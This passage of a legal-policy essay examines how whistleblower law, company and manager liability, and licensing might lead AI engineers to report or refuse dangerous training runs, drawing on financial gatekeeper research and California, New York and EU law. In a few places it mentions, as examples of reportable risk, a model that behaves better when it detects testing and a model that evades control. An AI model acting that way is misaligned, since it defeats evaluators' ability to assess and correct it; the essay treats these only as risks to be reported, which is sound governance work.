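A study of physical safety is closer to the engineer's situation. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that when American states raised unemployment benefits, workers reported more safety violations, and their workplaces then had fewer accidents. The workers did not need a bounty to report, only more income to fall back on if they lost their jobs. However, they were reporting breaches of established rules to an agency that could inspect the site and impose fines.

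### A duty to report suspicions

Gadinis and Mangels, unlike Van Loo, want a duty to report. Gadinis's summary of *Collaborative Gatekeepers* (2016) starts with a flaw in ordinary gatekeeper liability. Most financial laws punish a bank or law firm that knowingly or negligently fails to shut out a fraudulent client. The firm is safest if it never learns of the fraud, so it avoids looking closely.

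Money-laundering law removes much of this incentive by requiring banks to report suspicions that fall far short of proof. A bank that notices a gap in a client's reasons for a transaction, or a pattern that resembles past frauds, tells the authorities. They can keep the source of the report secret so that the bank's relationship with the client can survive if the client turns out to be honest. Gadinis and Mangels would extend this model to other kinds of financial misconduct.

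They expect suspicions to arise early, before the firm has earned much from the client or grown loyal to it. The authorities can also combine reports from people who each know only some of the facts. In the case of the training run, one engineer might notice that the model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, while another knows that the company has cancelled a safety test. Neither fact proves much alone, but a regulator who had both would have good reason to ask questions. Tuch supports the proposal and suggests that gatekeepers also share information with one another, because some will suspect nothing until they do.

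The model fits an employee less well than it fits a bank. A bank reports one customer among many, whereas the engineer reports the company that pays her. She may have worked there for years before the project began, so she may already be loyal to the company when she first becomes suspicious. Early reporting still helps in one way, because the company will have spent less on the training run and will lose less by stopping.

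Wilful ignorance also takes a different form, because the engineer who runs the tests can hardly avoid seeing the results, while her managers can avoid them by ordering fewer tests or letting fewer people see the results. A duty that fell only on engineers would give managers a reason to do both. Kraakman feared the same reaction from clients whose advisers have to police them. A legislator who copied the banking model would therefore do better to place the duty on the company as well and to require the tests.

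### From the Right to Warn letter to legislation

Before 2024, people arguing publicly about AI whistleblowers had little law to draw on. Ioannis Kampourakis, in *Whistleblowers as regulatory intermediaries* (2020), explains that American legislators usually protect whistleblowers as an addition to some other regulatory scheme, because the information helps the regulator, and have not treated speaking up as a general right of employees. No American regulator was responsible for preventing dangerous training runs, so no protection had developed for reporting them.

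That April, Daniel Kokotajlo announced that he had resigned from OpenAI, where he had worked on governance and safety, because he feared that the company was putting faster development ahead of safety. On leaving, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, his refusal put at risk shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated their value at $1.7 million to $2 million. In May the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign such agreements, which also forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. OpenAI then promised not to cancel anyone's shares and released most former employees from the terms.

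On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to voluntarily create anonymous reporting processes, support open criticism, stop enforcing agreements that forbid it, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. These are all reporting rights.

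In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC that the company's confidentiality agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. The SEC doesn't regulate AI safety, but its rule against silencing employees was one of the few that applied. AIWI credits the episode with influencing a federal bill and California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025.

### What the law gives an engineer in December 2026

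Neither the laws now on the books nor the pending federal bill would oblige an individual engineer to report a danger.

| Law | Status | What it does for a person who reports | Duty to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, and some employees who report a catastrophic risk | Only on the company, for certain incidents |
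| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Nothing specific to AI; the state's general whistleblower law applies | Only on the company, for certain incidents |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill in Congress | Would protect employees who report AI risks | None on the employee |
| EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive | In force | Protects people who report breaches of the AI Act | Only on the company, for certain incidents |

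SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify. The Labor Code section reproduced by Counsel Stack bars such a company from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. She may report it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate. The list does not include journalists, so the statute gives her less protection than the Right to Warn signatories wanted.

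The engineer with the training run may not count as a covered employee. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model that escapes control and injures someone. LawAI thinks a court could read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or to include only part of the safety team. Contractors are not covered, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangers. An employee who is not covered is still protected if she reasonably believes that the company has broken the law, for instance by misleading the public about catastrophic risks or departing from its own published safety framework.

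The danger must also be very large. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) requires a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI adds that the harm must come from a single incident and take one of three forms: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. If a person directs the model to carry out a cyberattack, the risk does not qualify, however large the attack. LawAI worries that employees will keep quiet because they cannot estimate these risks. An engineer with puzzling results from a half-trained model could well suspect a problem that Gadinis and Mangels would want her to report, and still doubt that the statute protects her.

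Reporting inside the company is easier. The California Legislature required large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to let covered employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose such a danger. According to *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, published by Tech Policy Press, the company must then update the employee every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except for any whom the report accuses.

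SB 53 requires only companies to report. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Large developers must also send summaries of their risk assessments. According to LawAI, however, companies need not report the kind of specific danger that their employees are allowed to disclose. The state therefore relies largely on employees who volunteer to warn it before an incident.

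New York's original RAISE Act would have given employees, contractors and subcontractors a similar right, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists that section among the parts the final version dropped. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* confirms the omission and notes that companies must still report incidents within 72 hours. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Engineers may have lost less than the omission suggests, because LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and protects reports of a serious danger to even one person. On those two points, engineers in New York have a broader right than those in California.

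Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect good-faith reports of AI security vulnerabilities, among other things, and make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against such reports. Employees who suffered retaliation could sue in federal court and recover double back pay. AIWI lists the bill as still moving through Congress.

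The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. They may use an internal channel or go straight to a public authority. They may also go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they have reason to think the public faces imminent danger. But an engineer has to connect her worry to a breach of EU law, and a frightening test result may not be one.

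### A report that nobody can act on

The obvious objection is that a report achieves nothing by itself. LawAI finds this weakness in California's SB 53. The law lets an engineer tell the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, but the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has broken a law. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

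Someone who receives a report and has the power to act on it may still not do so. DeMott recalls the case behind *Dirks v. SEC*, in which former officers of an insurance company failed to interest state regulators in its frauds. They told a securities analyst instead. The state impounded the company's records only after the analyst's clients had sold their shares and the price had collapsed.

Theranos shows how hard it can be to tell which report worked. Erika Cheung, a scientist there, wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories, which made a surprise inspection and shut the lab. Van Loo presents this as regulation working through its backup plan. DeMott focuses on another employee, Tyler Shultz, who complained to a state health department, a director and the chief executive before talking to the *Wall Street Journal*. She thinks the newspaper's articles probably doomed the company,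 partly because they pressured the federal agency. On either account, the employees' evidence mattered because an agency that could close a laboratory eventually acted on it.

Reporting can also be too slow for a training run, which may last only weeks. SB 53 gives the company a month before its first update to the employee, and the EU Directive generally gives authorities three months to tell her what they have done. A company could finish the run and start using the model before either deadline.

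European authorities are better placed in other respects. The Directive requires them to follow up diligently on reports. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine the company if it refuses. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far these powers extend to an unfinished training run.

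This objection is a good reason to give the recipient of a report more power, including the power to pause a run while it investigates, but a weaker reason to prefer refusals. Legislators can give a regulator that power in the same statute that protects the engineer's report, but would find it much harder to make the engineer indispensable to the company.

### Too many reports

A duty to report can also produce more reports than anyone can use. Suppose a report takes an engineer one hour and the penalty for wrongly staying silent is a year's pay. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so she is better off filing whenever she sees more than a 1 in 2,000 chance that a regulator will punish her silence. She will therefore report many things she does not believe are dangerous.

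Banks have faced this incentive for decades. J.P. Morgan paid $2.6 billion in penalties under money-laundering law after failing to spot Bernard Madoff's fraud, and in 2014 it hired 8,000 people to improve its compliance with that law. When Gadinis wrote in 2016, the US Treasury was receiving more than 1.5 million suspicious activity reports a year. By the 2023 fiscal year it was receiving about 4.6 million. In Switzerland, where the system began in the 1970s, Actico, which sells compliance software, puts the 2024 total at 15,141, or 59 reports every working day. That was 27.5% more than the year before, although Swiss officials had repeatedly said they preferred quality to quantity.

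Gadinis regards the volume of American reports as a sign that the system works. More than a hundred review teams from several agencies meet weekly or monthly to read the reports, which have helped in cases of tax evasion, mortgage fraud and insider trading. This answers the fear that the authorities would ignore all the reports, but it does not show how many were useful, or whether the authorities would have caught more criminals with fewer, better ones.

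There would be far fewer reports about AI. If 5,000 engineers each filed three reports a year to protect themselves, a regulator would receive 15,000, about as many as the Swiss office did in 2024. But they would be harder to assess. Investigators can compare the payments in a bank report with millions of others in a database. Checking a report about strange behaviour in a half-trained model may require a specialist to repeat the test, and LawAI says California's agencies still need access to such specialists.

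Engineers would file a flood of defensive reports mainly because they could be punished for silence, so the flood is a much stronger objection to a duty to report than to a right to report. An engineer who may report but need not has little reason to file a report she does not believe. A legislator who still wanted a duty could limit it to listed events, such as a failed safety test or an order to skip one. That would reduce the number of defensive reports, but the list would not include unfamiliar dangers, and engineers would need a protected right to report those.

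## The case for putting liability on the company and its managers

Licensing and reporting both depend on an engineer willing to act against her employer's wishes. Company liability is meant to change those wishes. If an AI developer has to pay for the harm its models cause, its managers have a financial reason to stop a dangerous training run themselves and to listen to the engineer who warns them.

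American employers are already liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Arlen and Kraakman note that the rule covers sales staff, clerks and truck drivers, even when they disobey express instructions. But after most accidents, the victim has to prove that some employee was negligent. Kraakman points out that this can be extremely difficult without evidence from the company, which has a strong incentive to withhold it. Choi recommends strict liability for AI, under which the victim would not have to prove negligence.

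### A $20 million precaution

Suppose the company could spend $20 million on more safety tests and better protection against theft before finishing the training run, and this would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $200 million to $100 million, so the precaution is worth five times what it costs. A company that has to pay for all the harm would save that $100 million in expected liability, so it would take the precaution.

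Now suppose that victims can sue only the engineer, who owns $5 million. She cannot lose more than she owns, so the precaution reduces her expected liability by only $50,000, from $100,000 to $50,000. She also has no authority to spend $20 million of the company's money, so her liability works only if it changes what the company does. According to Kraakman's survey, a company that is not itself liable faces only one liability cost, the higher pay that employees want for bearing the risk. The company could skip the precaution, pay her another $50,000 and still be $19.95 million better off. It would break even on the precaution only if 400 engineers with $5 million each stood to lose everything they owned, and few of them would have had any say in the decision.

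### Finding and preventing the fault

A company can also do more about the danger than an engineer can. Oded (2010), in *Inducing Corporate Compliance*, observes that liability cannot make employees change procedures they have no authority to change. An engineer can test her own part of the system carefully, but her employer can hire a second team to repeat the tests, stop paying bonuses for finishing early, or cancel the run.

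Victims would also struggle to work out which engineer to sue. One team may have chosen the training data, another the training method and a third the tests, before an executive approved the release. Kraakman's survey calls this the problem of "multiple agents". Sometimes no single employee is to blame, because several reasonable decisions combined to cause the harm. A liable company can investigate internally and discipline whoever was at fault. If it cannot find that person, it can still improve how it trains and screens staff.

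Strict liability has a drawback, however, in a field that relies on testing, because a company that examines its own conduct produces evidence against itself. Suppose thorough monitoring would cut the chance of a violation from 10% to 8%, but the records would raise the chance of a court tracing a violation to the company from 20% to 60%. The company's chance of having to pay would then rise from 2% to 4.8%, so it would be better off not monitoring.

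Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour a mixed rule for most misconduct. The company would face a high penalty, which a court would reduce if the company had monitored its staff, investigated problems and reported what it found. Even a company that had done all this would pay the harm divided by the probability of detection. If only one violation in four were detected, it would pay four times the harm. Oded suggests a simpler discount, in which a company that reports itself pays for the harm but not for the government's investigation.

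The drawback is smallest when everyone can see who caused the harm. It would matter more for a cyberattack by an AI system that investigators could not trace to a developer. Raising the penalty does not necessarily help. Hamdani and Klement argue that in professional services firms, such as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, penalties harsh enough to destroy the firm may discourage monitoring.

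### Who would really pay

An engineer whom victims sued might not have to pay even the $5 million, because her employer could indemnify her or buy insurance for her. According to Kraakman's survey, well-capitalised companies invariably protect their managers in one of these ways. *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification* (Mullin and Snyder, 2005) cites a survey in which 98% of American companies with more than 500 shareholders had liability insurance for directors and officers. Most engineers are not officers, but a developer competing for staff would probably offer them similar cover. If the company pays everything the engineer owes, the victims are in effect suing the company.

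Legislators can bar these arrangements. American states already do so for wilful crimes, although Mullin and Snyder report Christopher Stone's argument that companies often pay anyway. Some federal crimes require little or no proof of intent, so a conviction for one of them does not show that the employee acted wilfully, and companies need not tell the authorities about the payments. In some settlements, the SEC has also required defendants to promise not to recover the fine from their employer or an insurer.

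Even under a ban on indemnification, the company can raise an engineer's pay in advance to make up for the risk. Unlike indemnification, a raise preserves her reason to take care, because she keeps it whether or not she is careful and still loses her savings if the harm occurs. But the ban leaves her with a risk that the company could bear more easily.

Mullin and Snyder used a mathematical model to study when it is worthwhile to ban companies from paying their employees' fines. In their model, a company profits from a crime but has to pay an employee to commit it, and courts sometimes convict honest companies by mistake. A ban makes the crime more expensive, but employees of honest companies also want more pay for the risk of a wrongful conviction, and the ban burdens honest companies more than criminal ones. Mullin and Snyder found one good use for a ban, which is helping prosecutors get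 evidence. An employee offered a lower fine in return for evidence against the company has little reason to accept if the company would pay the fine anyway. An engineer who knew that executives had ignored her test results could be a valuable witness in such a case.

### When the company cannot pay either

The $20 million example works only if the company has enough to lose. A start-up worth $1 billion could never pay more than $1 billion in damages. It would therefore not spend the $20 million, because doing so would save it just $10 million in expected liability.

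The largest companies face the same problem when the harm exceeds what they are worth. Suppose a model could cause $10 trillion of damage and its developer is worth $1 trillion. Cutting the chance of the harm from 2% to 1% would save the public $100 billion on average, but would save the company only $10 billion. The company would pay $20 million for that reduction but not $20 billion, which it might lose by abandoning a very profitable model, even though the public would gain five times the larger cost. Company liability therefore still encourages cheap precautions against a catastrophe, but may fail when the only effective precaution is to give up the project.

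Under Kraakman's theory, this is the situation in which to consider holding other people liable. But the shortfall does not show that those people should be engineers. It would take 200,000 engineers with $5 million each to add another $1 trillion, so their money makes no real difference. Holding an engineer liable is therefore useful only if it leads her to prevent the harm.

### Fines and prison for employees

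Polinsky and Shavell (1993) argue in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* that the state should sometimes punish employees even when the company is fully liable, because the company may be unable to punish its own staff severely enough. It can dismiss a careless employee, but she may soon find another job, and if it sues her, it can recover no more than she owns.

In their example, an employee can cause an accident that does $500,000 of harm. The chance is 4% if she is careless and 1% if she takes care, which requires effort she values at $2,000. Care is worthwhile because it prevents $15,000 of harm on average. The company wants her to be careful, but the worst it can do after an accident is withhold her pay of about $32,300. Carelessness raises her chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, which costs her about $970 on average. That is less than the $2,000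 of effort she saves, so she is careless.

If the state adds a $100,000 fine, which it can collect from the employee but the company cannot, carelessness costs her about $4,000 on average, so she takes care. The company has to pay her an extra $1,000 on average for the risk of being fined, but its total cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because it has fewer accidents to pay for. Polinsky and Shavell would also subtract the fine from the company's damages so that it does not pay twice for the same harm.

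The state can collect more from employees than their employer can, because the threat of jail for not paying gives them a reason to borrow from friends and relatives. If the largest possible fine is still too small, Polinsky and Shavell would consider prison. They would keep strict liability for the company but punish only employees who fell below a set standard of care. Most people would meet the standard to avoid prison, so the state would seldom have to imprison anyone.

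The argument applies well to an engineer who skips a tedious security check that her employer wants done. It applies less well to the engineer with the dangerous training run, because she wants to be careful and her manager does not. Punishing her would help only if it led her to refuse, at the risk of losing her job, or to demand more money for continuing than the company was willing to pay.

The threat of punishment can also make employees too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if courts sometimes find careful people negligent, employees may take excessive precautions or avoid useful work. Suppose a medical model is worth $100 million to the public and carries a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion harm. The expected harm is only $10 million, so the model is worth building. But an engineer who receives none of the benefit, and could go to prison if the harm occurs, is safer if she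 blocks it. A liable company both earns money from the model and pays for the harm, so it has a reason to compare the two. In his survey, Kraakman credits Bruce Chapman with the argument that moving liability from individuals to the company protects against this overcaution.

### Liability for senior managers

If the law is going to punish individuals, senior managers are a better target than engineers. A chief executive can order the $20 million precaution, and identifying the chief executive requires no investigation. Managers also need some incentive of their own because, as Arlen and Kraakman note, managers of listed companies bear much of the cost of preventing misconduct but do not directly pay the company's damages.

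American courts already punish executives for some public health offences under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). Inspectors had twice found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Its president, John Park, said he had relied on subordinates to fix the problem. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he had taken part in it, although an executive who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence. Park was fined $250, but the penalties can be heavier. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

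Congress would need to create a similar offence for dangerous training runs. D'Onfro's *Corporate Stewardship* proposes a different arrangement, in which managers know in advance what they are responsible for. A company starting a high-risk project would have to appoint a steward, who would receive extra pay for agreeing to be personally liable if the company neglected specified precautions or caused specified harms. A steward who could not make the company comply would have to tell the regulator in confidence. D'Onfro expects stewards to report too much, but would let regulators decide which reports to pursue. At an AI developer, the steward might be the executive who approves large training runs.

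### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain has made named managers accountable across its banking industry. A parliamentary commission argued in 2013 that nobody is accountable unless a specific individual is, and complained that senior bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016. Regulators must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business it covers. The government had planned to presume managers responsible unless they proved otherwise, but dropped this before the regime began, according to Yonge, Howse and Harding in *New UK Regime to Strengthen Senior Management Accountability*.

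Most of the evidence about the regime's effects comes from surveys of bankers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, surveyed 140 firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). In that survey, 94% of the senior managers who responded and 96% of the firms said that the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA advised caution because it was questioning firms that it regulates. An independent survey of bank staff found a smaller change. The share who believed that their leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The regime may have caused some of that rise, but the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

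The effect seems strongest among people who are personally accountable. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, heard from almost 60 senior managers for *SMCR evolution and reform*. They described banks as more cautious about risk, but the study found less evidence of change among other staff, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*.

For *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024), Hickman and Brener interviewed senior people in the industry. As economists would expect, some said that managers now made decisions more conscientiously and documented them better, while others described managers who called in lawyers and avoided risks to protect themselves. When the UK accountability regime started, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* had reported that some bankers were avoiding senior posts or playing down their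 own importance. Hickman and Brener's interviewees generally thought that the regime had done little to hurt recruitment, and did not support reports that candidates were demanding "danger money".

Regulators have rarely punished anyone under the regime. In its first six years they took enforcement action against one person, Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, according to *Rumblings over UK review of ‘bad apples’ regime*, published by Risk.net. They fined him about £642,000 in 2018 after he tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. *Reforming Bank Culture* (Hickman, 2023) concluded that the regime was fit for purpose in principle but fell short in practice. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed, arguing that a rule that prevents misconduct leaves less to punish.

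A later case is closer to what might happen at an AI developer. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage a supplier.

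Britain plans to relax the rules, mostly for people below the top. Banks must currently certify every year that less senior staff in risky roles are fit to do their jobs. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several respondents complained the certificate had become a formality. The government intends to remove this requirement from primary legislation and let regulators design a lighter one, as part of an effort to halve the regime's overall burden. Senior managers will remain individually accountable, although some will no longer need a regulator's approval before they start. Many respondents were firms that the change would save money, so their complaints are weak evidence that certification does no good. Still, after ten years, the government has chosen to keep personal accountability mainly for the people who run the banks.

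A similar regime for AI developers could make one named executive responsible for deciding whether each large training run goes ahead. An engineer with alarming test results could send them to that executive in writing, and would not be liable for the run herself. The executive could not later claim ignorance or say that a committee had decided. But he would still work for the company and probably own shares in it, so if regulators punished executives as rarely as they have in Britain, he might well decide to finish the run.

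## Can an engineer who depends on one employer refuse?

Liability can make an engineer refuse only if she would lose more by obeying than by refusing. AI companies usually pay engineers partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years, and an engineer who leaves or loses her job normally forfeits any unvested shares. An engineer's shares can be worth more than everything else she owns, as Daniel Kokotajlo's were when he left OpenAI.

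### Comparing the two risks

Suppose the engineer with the dangerous training run has $4 million in unvested shares and $5 million in other assets. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of losing the shares by refusing to finish the run, refusing costs her $2 million on average. If she obeys and a court later holds her liable for the harm, she loses the $5 million. Obeying costs her more on average only if she thinks the chance of being held liable is above 40%, because 40% of $5 million is $2 million.

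She is unlikely to put the chance nearly that high. A court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and the finished model may have just a 2% chance of causing it. Even if victims won every lawsuit against her, obeying would cost her $100,000 on average, a twentieth of the cost of refusing. Damages of $100 million would make the two expected costs equal, but she does not have $100 million. If she refused, she would also lose her shares at once, while a lawsuit might take years, and her employer may have agreed to indemnify her.

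Legislators can change the penalty for obeying or the price of refusing:

| Rule (illustrative figures) | Average cost of refusing | Cost to her if punished for obeying | Chance of punishment at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages only | $2 million | $5 million | 40% |
| Loss of licence only | $2 million | $10 million in future pay | 20% |
| Prison only | $2 million | As bad as losing $40 million | 5% |
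| Damages, plus job protection that cuts the chance of losing her shares to 10% | $400,000 | $5 million | 8% |
| Damages, plus a $1 million reward for refusing | $1 million | $5 million | 20% |

A licensing board can act before anyone is hurt, so the chance of punishment could be much higher than the 2% chance of harm. But the board would have to catch and punish at least one in five engineers who obeyed such an order, and an understaffed board could hardly do that.

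Prison would work at a 5% chance of punishment, but even that is higher than the 2% chance of harm. Legislators could avoid waiting for an accident by making it a crime to continue a run after the model has failed a specified test. They would first need a test that experts accept.

Job protection appears weak in the table because 8% is still four times the chance of harm, but it matters more to an engineer who already wants to refuse. If she would give up $500,000 to keep a clear conscience, she obeys when refusing costs her $2 million and refuses when it costs $400,000, even if she faces no penalty for obeying. For such engineers, a right to refuse could be more effective than a duty to refuse backed by damages.

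These averages leave out fear of ruin. An engineer may fear losing her last $5 million more than losing shares she has never held, so a somewhat lower chance of liability would be enough to make her refuse. That fear would have to be very strong to make up for a twentyfold difference.

### Paying engineers to refuse

In *Beyond Liability*, Cunningham (2007) argues that the law relies almost entirely on threats to make gatekeepers do their jobs, and that threats can discourage useful work. Auditors have long resisted promising to look for fraud, and securities lawyers have resisted checking the facts behind share offerings. Professionals fear that once they show they can do a task, courts will hold them liable for failing at it. AI engineers might likewise avoid safety testing if finding a danger could make them liable for it.

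Cunningham writes about financial reporting, but some of the schemes he describes could be adapted for engineers. Hamdani and Kraakman suggested letting outside directors sue for a reward after a scandal if they proved they had done their jobs properly. The two also considered rewarding directors who resign in certain circumstances, which comes closer to paying an engineer to refuse.

Paying $2 million to every engineer who refused would offset the average cost of refusing in the example, but an engineer who was about to leave anyway could collect the money by objecting to a harmless project. The payment could instead depend on an independent panel agreeing that the run was dangerous. For an engineer who thought she had a one in four chance of convincing the panel, the reward would have to be $8 million to offset the same average cost.

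The panel would also have less evidence if her refusal succeeded, because nobody would see what the finished model could do. Reports are easier to reward, since the SEC can wait until it has proved a violation and imposed a penalty before it pays a whistleblower.

### How in-house lawyers respond to the same pressures

Researchers have studied in-house lawyers much more closely than AI engineers. Like the engineer, an in-house lawyer has one employer and may own its shares, but her profession also imposes duties that can conflict with her manager's orders.

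Kim's 2008 article *Gatekeepers Inside Out* split Kraakman's requirement that gatekeepers "can and will" prevent misconduct into four tests. A gatekeeper must be able and willing to monitor (look for misconduct), and able and willing to interdict (stop it).

Law Department Management Blog's *An analysis of the gatekeeping independence of inside and outside counsel* applied these tests to lawyers. It rated in-house lawyers better at monitoring, mainly because they can reach the relevant people and facts more easily. It rated outside lawyers slightly higher on capacity to interdict and much higher on willingness, because a law firm partner risks some future fees while an employee risks her job. This is one commentator's opinion, but an engineer would probably be rated similarly to in-house lawyers, since she sees test results that no outside auditor would see and could lose her job if she refuses.

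Kim (2005), in *The Banality of Fraud*, argued that when in-house lawyers go along with fraud, their situation usually explains it better than greed does. As employees they feel pressure to obey, their role as loyal agents encourages them to adopt the company's view of events, and as members of a team they feel pressure to conform. For engineers, unvested shares add to these pressures, because cancelling a promising model could make an engineer poorer even if she kept her job.

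Kim gives the example of General Motors, which recalled 2.6 million vehicles with a faulty ignition switch in 2014, after an eleven-year delay. The switch could stall the engine at speed and disable the airbags, and by October 2015 the company's compensation programme had attributed 124 deaths to it. GM's in-house lawyers knew by 2005 that one model tended to stall. In 2007 their department received a police report that correctly linked the switch to an airbag failure in a fatal crash, although none of the lawyers working on the cases recalled knowing about the report before 2014. In 2010 outside lawyers warned that a court might regard the company's inaction as egregious.

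Under a company policy in place since 2003, the lawyers were supposed to take serious unresolved safety problems to the general counsel, but none of them told him about a possible recall until December 2013. They only had to report to their own boss, not refuse any work or contact a regulator. Several held senior posts, so junior status does not explain their silence.

Kim proposed moving control of the legal department from managers to a committee of independent directors, protecting lawyers from retaliation, and limiting how much of their pay comes in shares. An AI developer could do the same for engineers who run safety tests. If half of the $4 million in shares had already vested, refusing would cost the engineer $1 million on average, and a 20% chance of liability would cost the same.

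Lawrence Hamermesh objected that managers would stop confiding in a general counsel who seemed like a police officer. Kim replied that Hamermesh had no evidence for this, and that changing whom lawyers report to would not turn them into troublemakers, because they would still feel pressure to be team players. The directors could also still dismiss them.

Surveys suggest that lawyers rarely refuse work. In a 1995 survey of 787 lawyers that Kim cites, 20% of lawyers in firms of more than a hundred had ever turned down an assignment that conflicted with their personal values, compared with 9% of in-house lawyers. Some in-house lawyers may simply have received fewer objectionable assignments, but one would expect such a gap if depending on a single employer discourages refusal.

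Independence alone does not ensure that people report violations. Since 1995, auditors have had a legal duty to tell the SEC about violations that their clients fail to correct. They reported only 29 between 1995 and 2003, although almost 12,000 companies were registered with the agency at the end of 1999.

### Evidence that in-house lawyers prevent misconduct

Kim's *Do Lawyers Make Good Gatekeepers?* (2021) reviewed studies of what happens to companies when lawyers have more influence. Their findings are more favourable than those of the surveys, and are why Kim is cautiously confident in general counsel.

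In *Executive Lawyers*, Morse, Wang and Wu (2016) used data on more than 3,000 American companies from 1995 to 2012 to compare those that hired a lawyer as a top executive with similar companies that did not. After the hire, failures of financial compliance, such as accounting violations and insider trading, fell by 50% relative to the other companies. Failures of broader monitoring, including securities fraud and other lawsuits, fell by 32%. Companies that hire a senior lawyer may have already decided to behave better, which would exaggerate the lawyer's effect. But Morse and colleagues think the figures more likely understate it, because companies that expect trouble have more reason to hire a lawyer.

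Morse and colleagues also tested whether paying lawyers in shares makes them less vigilant. Lawyers with strong share incentives did less monitoring and prevented 25% fewer breaches than an executive lawyer typically would. Their financial compliance work was no weaker. The study defines that work as tasks the lawyer has to sign off, which expose her to personal liability. It cites an earlier study which found that 93% of the people whom US authorities held responsible for financial misrepresentation had lost their jobs by the end of the enforcement period.

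This is some of the best evidence that personal liability can outweigh the incentives created by holding company shares. But the lawyers approved financial filings under established rules and could expect to lose their jobs if caught. An engineer who had to certify that a specified test had taken place would be in a similar position, while one with a general duty to prevent dangerous training runs would be more like the lawyers whose monitoring weakened.

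Alan Jagolinzer, David Larcker and Daniel Taylor studied a still narrower task, the general counsel's approval of executives' share trades. According to Law Department Management Blog's *General counsel make a difference in corporate governance, specifically insider trading*, they collected the insider-trading policies of 260 American companies. Many of these barred executives from trading shares around earnings announcements unless the general counsel approved. Executives generally made larger profits on trades during restricted periods, a sign that they were using inside information, but their profits were much smaller when they needed the general counsel's approval. Here an employee did restrain more powerful colleagues. But refusing a share sale costs the company almost nothing, while stopping a training run could cost it a great deal.

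Langevoort also points to a gloomier article by Burcu Avci and Nejat Seyhun. They examined federal lawsuits over alleged fraud from 1996 to 2014 and found that general counsel increased their own share sales by 63% during the periods in question. The timing suggests that many had noticed the problem and acted to protect themselves. If so, they were able to monitor for misconduct but unwilling to stop it.

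Langevoort adds that the favourable studies may show only that lawyers keep their companies out of trouble. A gatekeeper is supposed to uphold the law even when breaking it would be profitable. None of these studies tests what employees do about a project that is lawful and profitable but dangerous to outsiders. The engineer may see the training run as such a project.

An employee may also never notice that she has reached the point where she should refuse. Langevoort cites Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman, who studied companies in trouble with the SEC over their accounts. Many had started with optimistic but defensible accounting and gradually moved to accounting they could not defend. An engineer who has accepted one shortened safety test may find the next one easier to accept, and may never stop to compare shares with damages.

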